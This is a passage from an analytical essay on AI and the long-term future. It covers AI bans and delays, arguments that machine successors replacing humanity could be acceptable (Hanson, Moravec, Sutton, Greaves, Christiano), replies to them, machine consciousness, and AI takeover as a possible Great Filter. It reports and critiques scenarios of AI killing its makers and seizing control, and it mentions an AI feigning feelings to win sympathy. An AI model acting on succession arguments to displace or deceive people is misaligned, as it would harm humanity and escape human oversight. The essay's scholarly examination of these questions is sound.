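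These weaknesses make a lock-in of billions of years less likely than one of a few thousand. MacAskill's argument depends on whether something decided early keeps affecting the value of the future, not on whether any particular regime survives unchanged. If the United States or China won a contest for supremacy, the winner might go through many forms of government, and it could still matter a great deal which of them had won. Lasting influence of this kind needs much less stability than keeping a constitution unamended forever. He estimates, as a personal judgement, that the variance in the future's value (how widely the possible outcomes are spread) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

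### Refusing to build advanced AI

A civilisation that feared these dangers might decide never to build advanced AI, and that decision could limit it permanently. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome plateauing. Such a society might be peaceful and fair, but it might also never cure most diseases or learn to live beyond Earth, which the Sun will make uninhabitable in about a billion years.

Refusing AI would not by itself stop other progress, because human scientists would go on working and small improvements compound. Productivity growing by only 0.1 per cent a year would increase about 20,000-fold in 10,000 years. A society without AI might therefore still develop fusion power, long lives and space travel, but later than it would have with AI. Its progress would stop for good only if some discoveries were beyond biological minds, even improved ones, or if the ban spread from AI to most of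 science.

A ban on AI is also hard to keep. Bostrom notes that a single country that broke an agreement to give up a technology could undo the benefit for everyone, and that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely something is to end it. A permanent ban would need inspections that never lapsed and a government that never fell. AI-run enforcement might be the surest way to provide both, but the ban was meant to prevent it. Without it, a ban would probably delay AI for a long time rather than permanently.

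Delaying AI does much less harm than banning it permanently. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, and Bostrom calls even several million years "brief" compared with how long a civilisation could last. People alive today would suffer most of the harm from a delay, because some of them would die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure.

Other dangers would continue during the delay. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. Suppose this is right, that building AI now would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that AI, once built safely, would remove the other dangers. A century's delay would then improve the overall chance of survival only if it brought the risk from AI below about 12 per cent. If the background risk were much lower, which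 seems more plausible for extinction, even a small improvement in safety would justify the wait.

A delay in AI development can still gradually become permanent. An agency that had inspected every data centre for a century would have the powers and staff to continue, and officials who had spent their careers on the ban might see every proposal to end it as reckless. Those who begin a delay can reduce this risk by saying in advance what evidence would justify ending it, keeping research on safe AI legal, and letting the agency's powers expire unless a new vote renews them.

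## If machines replaced their makers, would civilisation have survived?

If humans died out while machines kept mining ore, running laboratories and building their own replacements, an observer could see that technology and science had continued. It would be harder to see whether anything worth having had survived. People who welcome machine successors and people who dread them often misunderstand each other because some are asking whether technology and science would continue, and others whether anything worth having would survive.

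### Would it still be our civilisation?

Most imaginable machine successors would meet the definition of a technological civilisation, probably including two doubtful cases. The first is a single AI that runs everything through millions of identical copies. Some people would hesitate to call the copies a society, but they would do what a society does if they divided up the work and trained their replacements. The second is a machine with one fixed goal, which would do research only while the results were useful to it. Its science might stop once it had little left to discover, but it would still have the knowledge it had gained.

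It is less obvious that the civilisation would be ours. If aliens landed, killed everyone and built their own factories, Earth would still have industry, but the civilisation that began here would have ended. Unlike the aliens, machines that we built would inherit our chemistry, mathematics and libraries.

The economist Robin Hanson bases a whole case on this inheritance in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). It has four steps:

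1. A person's "genes", in a very wide sense, include anything in that person that shapes how they and their descendants behave.
2. For at least ten thousand years, culture has carried more of these genes than DNA has.
3. People are giving AI systems many of their own cultural traits, including humour, friendship, law and curiosity, so that the systems can work among them. AIs that build other AIs will tend to pass these traits on.
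4. AIs are therefore our descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that look after their descendants, even very strange ones, so it is an evolutionary mistake to fight them.

Hanson compares fearing AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those who stayed. Until somebody lives in space, anyone's descendants might end up there or on Earth, so there are not yet two sides.

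*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about how ideas spread, accuses Hanson of a basic confusion. The objection is understandable. A violinist in Osaka may owe a great deal to Bach without being descended from him, and parents who had lost all their children would not feel they still had descendants because a neighbour was using their recipes. Natural selection also doesn't determine what people ought to want, since it has presumably favoured jealousy and revenge at times.

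The step about traits is also doubtful. Hanson expects developers to train AIs to fit into a human economy, and concludes that the AIs will have something like human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), thinks Hanson draws this conclusion too quickly. An employee can fit in well at a firm while caring only about the salary. Hanson also expects law and social pressure to keep AIs peaceful, but Carlsmith doubts that these would still work if AIs held most of the physical power.

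Hanson's argument works much better as an answer to whether civilisation would continue. A civilisation passes on its knowledge and practices by teaching, and the pupils need not be related to their teachers. Roman law outlived the Roman Empire in this way. If machines learned our science from us and carried it on, our civilisation would have continued in much the same sense as it does from one human generation to the next. This would be equally true if the machines felt nothing or tortured one another.

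### Pride in our successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the prospect of machines succeeding humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a "postbiological" world in which humanity's artificial offspring had taken its place, and he denied that this would be oblivion. In a 1994 talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected robots that could learn like mammals within about half a century. In *Robot* (1999), he argued that the machines would grow out of us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we could see them as our children and want them to go further than we did, as parents do. He also thought that many people would join the machines by uploading their minds into computers.

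The argument is hard to dispute if the machines will share our goals and values, but comparing them to children does not support that premise. Evolution gives babies a capacity for affection, boredom and shame, and parents build on it. A machine has only what its makers put in and whatever else its training happens to produce.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error), relies less on resemblance. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession, either to AI or to people who have enhanced themselves with it, is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation speaks for the whole of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

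Sutton's claim about power is less certain than he makes it sound. The cleverest people do not rule everyone else, partly because they have no common cause, and a reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay made the same point about AIs. Clever machines with different aims might have no more reason to unite against humans than clever people have to unite against everyone else. Even if Sutton is right about what will happen, the outcome could be a disaster, and he allowed that some forms of succession would be bad.

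Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming it. He divides the history of the universe into stages, from dust to stars, from planets to life, and now from living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to designed things. He thinks people should be proud to have begun this stage. An abstract for his talk *The future of AI* also recommends courage and a sense of adventure. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he has also argued that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He told Patel that humanity's record was poor, and that we should not feel entitled to run the future just because we were here first.

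Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, so calling AIs our offspring is no reason to trust them with power. A Russian who was sick of the tsar in 1900 would still have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton answered that people should try to make any change voluntary, which most of his critics would surely accept. But if he is right that the change is inevitable, people can't refuse it, so it wouldn't be voluntary.

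### The impartial case

Greaves argues more cautiously that if machines matched humans in intelligence and capacity for well-being, their replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. This argument does not depend on pride or family feeling.

This follows most easily if the goodness of the world is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives, a view philosophers call totalism. Suppose machines kill eight billion people who would each have had 40 more good years, a loss of 320 billion good years. A society of 100 billion happy machines would make up for that loss in a little over three years.

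Many readers will take that result as a reason to reject totalism. Its main rivals include "person-affecting" views, on which, roughly, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. The killings are worse for the people who die, but the machines' happiness may not make up for that, because if the machines had never existed, it would have been worse for nobody. Greaves says that it is unclear what such views imply about extinction in general, and that views on which suffering matters far more than happiness may not treat early extinction as bad at all. She claims only that replacement *need not* be a catastrophe, which leaves open how often it would be one.

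### The fragility of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about superintelligent AI, thinks it almost always would be. He makes the case in *Value is Fragile* (2009). It can be set out in four premises:

1. What makes a future worth having depends on many separate things that humans value.
2. With some of these, the loss of just one would remove almost all the worth.
3. Valuable things come about because somebody who values them takes action to create them.
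4. A machine that did not inherit human values reliably and in detail would almost certainly lack at least one that was essential.

If all four are true, a future under such a machine would contain almost nothing of value. Yudkowsky gives three examples of minds that each lack one human value. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that wanted the feelings we enjoy, but did not care whether they were about anything real, would feel that it had made discoveries and helped its friends when it had discovered nothing and had no friends. A mind that put no value on experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky is not sure this is possible. Bostrom compares a whole society in which nobody experiences anything to a Disneyland without children.

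*Complexity of value*, an explanation of the idea on the AI Alignment Forum, compares fragility to dialling a phone number with nine of its ten digits correct, which does not connect you to someone 90 per cent similar to your friend. The danger grows with the number of essential parts. If a good future needs 20 separate values, and training has a 95 per cent chance of getting each one right, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent. If training tended to get either all the values right or none of them, the chance would be close to 95 per cent.

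Yudkowsky would be delighted by a galaxy of beings unlike us, even if he couldn't understand their pleasures. But he does not expect such a galaxy to appear unless somebody who wants it helps to make it.

One objection is that any intelligent machine would get bored, because it would have to try new things to find better ways of reaching its goals. *In Praise of Boredom*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, replies that an efficient machine would explore only as long as doing so helped it reach its goals. A machine with a million years ahead of it might spend a thousand of them exploring and the rest repeating the best thing it had found. Humans, by contrast, want novelty for its own sake. The reply is convincing for a machine without rivals. If many machines competed, those that kept looking for improvements might overtake those that stopped, although even they would explore because it was useful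 and not because they enjoyed it.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the pessimism to a stereotype. People imagine a "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligence whose only goal is to turn everything into paperclips, and assume that without extraordinary efforts AIs will have alien or random preferences. Today's systems learn from vast amounts of human writing, so their preferences are unlikely to be random. But a system can learn a great deal about what people value without adopting those values, as a con man does with his victims.

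The premise that one loss can ruin everything depends on intuitions that not everybody shares. A strict hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure matters, would not object to one perfect experience repeated for ever. Humans may also fail Yudkowsky's standard. Hanson argues that human values have changed enormously over the centuries, mostly through competition, chance and economic growth rather than careful thought, and that they will keep changing even without AI. If small differences in values can ruin the future, human descendants may ruin it too.

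Carlsmith finds this uncomfortable, because the consistent response would be to try to control what future people value. He suggests asking what Aristotle, who defended slavery, would think of us after hearing all our reasons for abolishing it. If Aristotle would agree, the change was an improvement by his own standards. If he would still be horrified, as Hanson's account of history seems to imply, it is hard to see why Hanson thinks anyone should welcome a change that would horrify them even once they fully understood it.

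### Which machines should we be glad of?

In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked which machines would make good successors even if nobody had managed to give them human values. He first distinguished whether a machine deserves our moral concern from whether we should be glad to see it get what it wants, two questions that people often confuse. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)*, which discusses his argument, compares moral concern for machines to our concern for animals. Many people think that pigs deserve much better treatment without wanting pigs to run the world. Christiano worried that people who rightly cared about the welfare of AIs would slide into approving of whatever AIs chose to do.

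He also doubted the comparison with children. Companies are human creations too, and one could just as reasonably imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy and maximising its profits.

Christiano would count an AI as a good successor only if he preferred putting it in charge to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an AI that does what people want and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If the first outcome is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, the successor has to be worth at least 0.9. He guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to give AI human values, but said that further thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent.

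Christiano admits that his example of a machine that might be an acceptable successor is implausible. Programmers simulate a planet until intelligent life evolves on it, and shortly before the simulated people reach our level, the programmers show them the real world and give them control of it. He thinks this might be acceptable under a version of the golden rule, because the simulated people would be in the position we would be in if somebody were simulating us. If every civilisation that faced a 10 per cent risk of extinction gave its place to decent strangers instead of taking that risk, more decent civilisations would survive. To avoid rewarding ruthless ones, each civilisation would first check that its strangers would do the same for others.

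A sceptic can answer that these strangers would pass because they were so much like us, with a history of evolution and cooperation, so the example tells us little about machines produced by training. Christiano would still rather build an AI that leaves people in charge, even if an independent one would probably be a good successor, because people could then keep thinking and hand over later if they wanted to. Once they had handed over, they could not reverse the decision.

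Christiano was mainly concerned with what a successor would do with the rest of the universe, and largely set aside what would happen to the people on Earth. In his 2024 essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates the worry that AIs will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments from the worry that AIs with the wrong values will shape a worthless future. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. So we can justify treating somebody as an enemy for trying to kill us, but not merely for having different values.

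Carlsmith adds that a utilitarian with enough power would have the same problem as a paperclip maximiser, because human bodies are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. In theory, the utilitarian should replace them with something more efficient.

It is easy to tolerate the sect when its paperclips only fill a garden. It would be much harder if the sect were about to inherit nearly all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach, because nobody else would then have anywhere to live differently. A liberal could reasonably want to divide up those resources in advance without wanting to ban paperclips.

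### Is it wrong to replace people, whatever follows?

Many people think that weighing futures in this way overlooks the right of everyone alive not to be killed. A benefit to others does not cancel that right, which is why a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs. An AI that took over by killing people would therefore do a terrible wrong, however well its own society turned out, and so would anyone who deliberately helped it.

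This seems right, but it applies only to a replacement that involves killing, or at least force. If everybody freely decided not to have children, the last person would die within about 120 years and nobody's right to life would have been violated. Anyone who still thinks that would be a disaster needs a reason other than the right to life.

Torres argues that people who would accept the end of our species as long as machines came afterwards are in favour of human extinction, whatever they say about wanting to prevent it. That is fair if "human" means *Homo sapiens*. But an advocate of succession could accept the label and ask what is so bad about that kind of extinction if nobody suffers. Torres's distinction between going extinct and being extinct supplies part of an answer. In practice, going extinct would almost certainly involve suffering, because billions of people are unlikely to give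 up having children all at once unless somebody forces or tricks them.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the work on gradual disempowerment, bases his case against replacing humanity mainly on consent. He argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would require force or trickery, and neither would make it right. He also accuses advocates of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then acting as if they had shown that the most likely forms are good. He adds that humans could become much wiser, individually and together, and would then be better placed to decide.

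Most of Kulveit's essay is about why the idea spreads. People who build powerful AI know that it may be dangerous, and they would like to think of themselves as heroes, which they can do if humanity's replacement is a great step forward. In the comments on the LessWrong version, a reader objected that explaining why people believe something does not show that it is false, and that someone could similarly explain fear of AI by the pleasure of feeling that one knows a terrible secret. Kulveit answered that questions about value are so hard that a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost anything, and that hardly any philosophers support the kinds of succession he has in mind. The reader was right about the logic. We can use people's motives to decide whose arguments to check with special care, but we still have to check them. Greaves's conditional argument, for example, does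 not look like wishful thinking by an engineer.

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring our own kind more directly in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He denied that the universe has a point of view, which Sutton asks people to take. Williams held that things matter to us from our standpoint as human beings, and that "it's a human being" can be a good reason to help someone without any further theory behind it. In one of his examples, wise and well-meaning aliens arrive to run the world, and their impartial plans have no place for us as we are. Williams thought that a person who asks only whether the aliens have reasoned correctly overlooks the question of whose side to be on.

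The obvious objection is that racists also ask people whose side they are on. Williams thought the cases differ because racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims about the people they despise. Critics can reply that a racist who made no such claims would be no better. Even if Williams is right, loyalty to humans would justify resisting a replacement but not cruelty to machines. Some cases would also remain hard, since a loyal human might well count Moravec's uploaded people as family if they kept their memories and friendships.

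### Four successors

Applying the positions to particular machines makes their disagreements clearer. In each of these four cases, humans are gone and the successor runs a self-sustaining machine industry.

| Successor | Technology and science | Impartial concern for welfare | Fragility of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and expands | Continue | Nearly everything lost, unless it creates beings with good lives | Nearly everything lost |
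| Sentient, with one narrow aim | Continue, though research may stop | Depends on how many minds there are and how they feel | Nearly everything lost |
| Sentient and suffering | Continue | Probably worse than extinction | Nearly everything lost, or worse |
| Sentient, with varied and flourishing lives | Continue | Little or nothing lost | Little lost, but very unlikely without human values |

The column on technology and science hardly changes between rows, so we can't judge whether an outcome is good by whether civilisation survives in this sense. The table leaves out the views about rights and loyalty, which would apply in much the same way to every row. In all four cases, killing people to make way for the successor would be wrong, and someone who shared Williams's loyalty would see a loss.

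Greaves notes that a machine that feels nothing might still produce something of value by creating other beings whose lives go well. Christiano doubted that this would happen by luck. Even if the objects a machine made turned out to have pleasant experiences, it would be making them for some other purpose, and would not make many of them or make them very happy. A machine may be more likely to create suffering by accident. Pain is widespread among animals, presumably because it helps guide behaviour. A machine that did not care about suffering might build millions of workers that could feel pain, simply because such workers performed better.

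When a sentient machine has one narrow aim, the number of minds matters most. If a single conscious AI turned a whole solar system into paperclips and enjoyed it, a comment in *Intro to caring about AI alignment as an EA cause* points out, nearly all the matter that could have supported good lives would still have gone into something worthless. If the AI instead used a trillion happy copies of itself, someone who cared only about total welfare might call the result very good, but Yudkowsky would call it one experience repeated a trillion times.

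The suffering successor shows why sentience is not a good sign in itself. A society of miserable machines would count as the survival of intelligent, sentient life, so its rise would not be a catastrophe under Greaves's extinction-based definition. It would be one under her broader test, which compares expected value. Of the four successors, the suffering one is also the only one that most people would want to prevent even if that meant leaving the planet empty.

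Almost everyone could find something to like in the flourishing successor. The remaining disputes are about how likely it is and how it would come to power. Yudkowsky thinks it would need to inherit human values in detail, while Hanson expects much of that inheritance to happen through ordinary business. A reader's comment on *Alignment and succession*, a critique of the case for replacing humans, defends a successor that would value variety and not maximise any single quantity. Those traits make the successor more attractive, but they don't give anyone the right to force it on people who don't want it.

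### Not knowing whether machines feel

All of this depends on knowing which successor we are looking at, and nobody does, because scientists disagree about what makes even a human brain conscious. In 2025 *Nature* published a test of two leading theories by the Cogitate Consortium, a group that included supporters of both. The supporters agreed in advance on what each theory predicted, and researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at pictures. Some of the results went against each theory.

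The two theories disagree sharply about whether computers could be conscious. Global workspace theory holds, roughly, that a system is conscious if it makes information available to many of its parts at once, which a computer might do. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and its main supporters think an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. If they are right, a machine civilisation could gain or lose its experiences by changing its chips, without any outward sign.

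In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities published the first results from a model that combines many rival views of consciousness. The evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but it was not decisive, and it was much weaker than the evidence against very simple chatbots being conscious. A machine successor would be far more capable than the 2024 models, so even a confident answer about them would not settle whether the successor would be conscious.

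Asking the machines whether they are conscious would not help much either. Kulveit describes two pressures on what AI systems say about themselves. Companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while chatbot characters that claim to be conscious, or that form close bonds with their users, tend to spread because they attract more human help. A model may therefore deny or claim feelings for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it has any. A superintelligence that wanted people's sympathy could presumably claim feelings much more convincingly than any chatbot.

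Some invented numbers show how much this matters to Christiano's test, which a successor passes only if it is worth at least 0.9. Suppose a successor would be worth 0.95 if it were sentient and nothing if it were not. It passes only if people are at least about 95 per cent sure that it is sentient. Now suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of being sentient and, if sentient, a one in four chance of being miserable, which is worth −0.95. Its expected value is then 0.8 × (0.75 × 0.95 − 0.25 × 0.95), or 0.38, well below 0.9. If misery were more likely than happiness, better evidence of sentience would lower the successor's expected value.

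Uncertainty about whether the machines would be sentient matters more to some positions than to others. It doesn't affect whether technology and science would continue, or whether killing people is wrong, and it hardly affects Williams's appeal to loyalty. Yudkowsky considers sentience necessary but far from sufficient. The uncertainty matters most to anyone who would accept replacement on impartial grounds, because the same machines might be the best thing ever to come from Earth or have no value in themselves.

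This gives even a supporter of succession a reason to wait. If people replaced themselves with machines that turned out to feel nothing, nobody would be left to regret or correct the mistake. If they waited and the machines were sentient all along, people could still hand over control later. Waiting could be cruel if sentient machines were working against their will, as Sutton's remark about slavery suggests. But people could avoid making machines suffer or forcing them to work, in case they were sentient, without giving them control of the planet.

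## Could AI explain why no alien civilisation has been seen?

Astronomers have listened for radio signals from other civilisations since 1960. They have also looked for laser pulses, huge structures passing in front of stars, and the waste heat of industries far larger than ours. They have not confirmed any such signs of technology, which they call "technosignatures". The astronomer David Brin named this absence the Great Silence. Our galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old, so other civilisations seem to have had plenty of chances to arise before ours. People often call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

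If AI nearly always ended the civilisations that built it, that might explain why we have seen no alien civilisations. Their absence would then support the premise that AI endangers technological civilisations in general, while all the other evidence for that premise comes from Earth. However, the AI might survive, and an AI that could build factories and spacecraft should be about as easy to see as its makers would have been.

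### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson 1998) gave the puzzle its best-known form. Space near us looks dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have only a tiny chance of giving rise to life that lasts and expands. The Great Filter is whatever makes that chance so small. It might be one nearly impossible step or a series of difficult ones. Hanson thought that the usual accounts from biologists, astronomers, physicists and social scientists, taken together, imply a much weaker filter than the apparent lack of life nearby requires, so at least one of those accounts must be wrong.

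The possible steps, in order, are a suitable star and planet, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, bodies with many cells, animals clever enough to use tools, and a civilisation like ours spreading through space. Humanity has passed all but the last, which AI might prevent.

As early as 1996, a member of a mailing list suggested that the filter might lie ahead of us, and that AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems if anything was to survive. Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, replied that if the filter did lie ahead, we would have only one chance in 10^20 of starting an expanding wave of settlement. On that estimate, an explanation based on AI alone would have to account for twenty factors of ten. If AI ruined 99 civilisations in every 100, it would account for only two of them.

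### Garrett's calculation

In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down an equation for the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we might hear from:

N = R · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_t · L

- N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals now.
- R is the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year, averaged over its history.
- f_p is the fraction of stars that have planets.
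- n_e is the average number of planets in each of those systems that could support life.
- f_l is the fraction of those planets on which life begins.
- f_i is the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves.
- f_t is the fraction of planets with intelligent life that produce an advanced technological civilisation.
- L is the number of years for which such a civilisation goes on sending signals.

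The first three numbers multiply to about 0.1, and astronomers know them fairly well. Garrett also takes 0.1 for the product of the three that concern life, intelligence and technology, though he calls this highly optimistic and notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The equation then becomes

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L.

In other words, the Galaxy produces one new civilisation a century, and N equals the number of centuries each one lasts. Garrett puts that lifetime, L, at 100 to 200 years because he expects AI to bring civilisations down before they can settle other planets. That gives one or two civilisations in the Galaxy at any time. One of them is presumably ours, so it would not be surprising that we have heard from no others.

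The calculation shows that short lifetimes would fit the silence, but much longer ones would too. If L were 10,000 years, there would be 100 civilisations. Scattered evenly over a disc 100,000 light years across, they would typically be more than 4,000 light years from their nearest neighbours. Garrett says that radio leakage like ours would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. Telescopes could pick up stronger beams, such as military radar, from much further away, but the most sensitive ones cover only a tiny part of the sky at once. Radio searches would therefore probably have found nothing even if civilisations lasted 50 times as long as Garrett supposes.

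The optimistic values matter even more. If the product for life, intelligence and technology were one in a billion instead of one in ten, the Galaxy would produce about one civilisation in ten billion years. We would be that civilisation, and we would not need AI to explain why we hear no others.

### Why the exceptions matter

L is an average, and a few very large values can dominate an average. Suppose that AI destroys 99 in every 100 civilisations after 200 years, while the remaining one learns to control it and lasts 100 million years. The average lifetime is

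0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 100,000,000 ≈ 1,000,000 years,

and N is about 10,000. AI would have ruined almost everyone who built it, yet the Galaxy would be full of old civilisations, with the nearest perhaps 450 light years away. To keep the average below 400 years, no more than one civilisation in 500,000 could last so long.

Even that is too generous, because the equation counts civilisations but doesn't include how far each of them spreads. At a rate of one a century, the Galaxy would have produced 100 million civilisations in ten billion years. If one in 500,000 survived, there would have been 200 survivors, each with 100 million years to travel. Any one of them could have reached every star. To explain why none has, the filter would have to stop all, or very nearly all, of the 100 million.

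When Garrett writes that "almost all" technological civilisations collapse, therefore, the exceptions must be extremely rare. Most dangers leave more survivors. Wars, plagues and famines have ended many human societies, but others have always escaped through luck, distance or good government.

### How a small risk becomes a strong filter

A modest danger can become nearly inescapable if it recurs often enough. The physician John Sotos built a simple model of this for civilisations whose members could each bring everything down. In the model of Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, E is the number of people or groups with the means to end their civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that the civilisation is still communicating after y years is

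(1 − P)^(E·y).

Half of all civilisations will have gone silent after about 0.7/(E·P) years, and their average lifetime cannot exceed 1/(E·P).

Sotos was thinking mainly of engineered diseases. He argues that any evolved species will suffer from inherited illnesses and want to cure them, and that the knowledge needed for a cure can also be used to cause harm. Between 2008 and 2015, about 180,000 people each wrote at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques. Sotos imagines that hospitals might one day employ a million people to design viruses as treatments. If each of them had one chance in a billion of ending civilisation in a given year, the median lifetime of a civilisation would be about 700 years. After 56,000 years, or 80 halvings, only about one civilisation in 10^24 would be left, and the visible universe has about 10^24 stars.

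This is a much stronger filter than anything in Garrett's paper, and it comes from a risk that would look tiny to the people living with it. But it depends on the risk staying the same for tens of thousands of years. Sotos defends that assumption by arguing that there may be a very large number of possible attacks, each needing its own defence. If there were a million kinds of attack and each took a year to counter, the danger would last a million years. Each defence would also have to be manufactured, distributed and used in time.

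A more serious weakness of the model is its assumption that all civilisations face the same risk. Sotos points out that differences between individuals make matters worse, since one person determined to destroy everything is enough. Differences between civilisations, however, make it more likely that some survive. Suppose one civilisation in a million cuts its total risk to one in a billion a year, perhaps by watching its laboratories very closely. Almost all of these civilisations would still exist after 56,000 years, so the surviving share would be about one in a million, which is a billion billion times larger than one in 10^24.

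Sotos's equation applies to any technology, and he allows that E could include machines able to end a civilisation as well as people. AI could also raise E by giving millions of untrained people the skills of an expert biologist. In one respect, however, a plague is clearly a better explanation of the silence than a hostile superintelligence, which could build spacecraft after killing its makers.

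### The visibility objection

The central objection, which Hanson made briefly on his blog, is that an unfriendly superintelligence cannot be what keeps space empty, because we should be able to see it. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) develops the argument. The filter is whatever stops matter from becoming "expanding, lasting life". An AI that wiped out its makers and then spread across the stars in pursuit of its own goals would itself be expanding and lasting, so it would have passed the filter. If many civilisations had built such AIs, we should see the results, or the AIs should have reached Earth long ago and used it for something else.

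In *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a commenter makes the same point, arguing that a rogue AI that colonised the universe would be as visible as its alien makers would have been if they had done it themselves. Either would count as getting through the filter, and we have seen no sign of either.

The objection also applies to the Drake equation, where L is the length of time a civilisation sends detectable signals. Those signals need not stop when the civilisation's biological members die. If a machine successor kept the transmitters running for a million years, L would be a million years. Garrett's figure of 100 to 200 years therefore holds only if the machines stop transmitting too. He treats the absence of any sign of machines spreading through the Galaxy as further evidence for a filter, but it counts against a filter in which AI takes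 over and thrives.

AI replacing its makers would not easily explain why we have seen no alien civilisations, because the AI successors could spread visibly themselves. Garrett's optimistic estimate is 100 million civilisations in our galaxy. If AI replaced its makers in all of them, and only one successor in a million spread visibly, there would still have been 100 visible expansions.

We would be unlikely to see such an expansion coming if it moved at close to the speed of light. An AI that set out from 50,000 light years away at 99 per cent of that speed would arrive only about 500 years after the light from its departure. But speed doesn't explain why none arrived during the billions of years when Earth had only microbes, unless we live in one of the few places that every such AI has so far missed.

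None of this shows that AI is safe. The objection concerns what happens after AI destroys its makers, so it would hold even if AI killed every species that built it. Anyone who uses AI to explain why we see no alien civilisations also has to explain why we don't see the machines.

### Perhaps the machines perish too

The most direct reply is that AI is destroyed along with its makers, either in a war or because it still depends on the industry it has wrecked. This explains the silence only if nearly every civilisation is ruined during the period when its AI is strong enough to destroy it but too weak to replace it. That period might last a century on some planets and barely exist on others, where robots might already run most of the factories when AI first becomes dangerous.

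A filter is also much weaker if the survivors of each collapse can rebuild and try again. If each attempt to get past this stage had a 1 in 100 chance of success, a civilisation that made ten attempts would have a chance of nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.99^10) of getting through at least once.

Sotos gives one reason why machine societies might be fragile even after becoming independent. Designed software is likely to vary less than living things, so a program written to destroy machines might spread through them more easily than a disease through animals. His equation would then apply to the machines, with E as the number of them able to write such a program. But he also says civilisations on several planets should be treated as separate, because one attack might not reach them all. If the machines had spread to other stars before the attack, some would probably survive, especially if they had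 stopped exchanging software.

### Perhaps machines never become more than tools

Another explanation is that machines stop because nobody is left to use them. Dougan (2026) proposes in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that intelligent species die out peacefully by having too few children. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to stay steady. The world average was 5.3 in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. Dougan calculates that if the average settled at about 1.35, the population would fall to ten million around 2550 and to 10,000 around 3000. At 0.6, it would fall to 10,000 by 2434.

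Dougan expects the same decline in births elsewhere because species that build civilisations have few predators and so need fewer young, medicine saves most of those that are born, contraception gives parents a choice, and a comfortable life offers them other things to do. A shrinking population might become poorer and start having more children again, but AI would keep its standard of living high.

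Dougan doubts that the machines would then carry on alone and spread through the Galaxy, because he thinks they will probably never become conscious. He expects them to remain tools and to stop operating when the last person dies, since no one will need them. Part of his evidence is that we have seen no alien civilisation. If machines elsewhere had become conscious, he argues, they would have colonised the universe and we would have seen them.

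Dougan's reasoning about consciousness is circular as an explanation of the silence, because it uses the absence of alien machines to show that machines stay tools, and then uses the claim that they stay tools to explain their absence. Consciousness also has little to do with whether a machine keeps running. Bacteria spread effectively without it, as far as anyone knows, and a thermostat keeps controlling the heating in an empty house. If the last members of a dying species told their machines to look after their libraries for ever, or to carry copies to other stars, the machines could do so without feeling anything, though they would need working factories and suitable instructions.

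The decline in births would also have to be almost universal. If a community of one million people kept growing by 1 per cent a year while everyone else dwindled, it would have about 21 billion members after a thousand years, if it had room. Dougan thinks rich societies do not reverse a fall in births, and no advanced economy has yet done so. But a single group that kept its high birth rate while using modern medicine would be enough to make the prediction wrong, on Earth or anywhere else.

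### Perhaps AI sees no reason to expand

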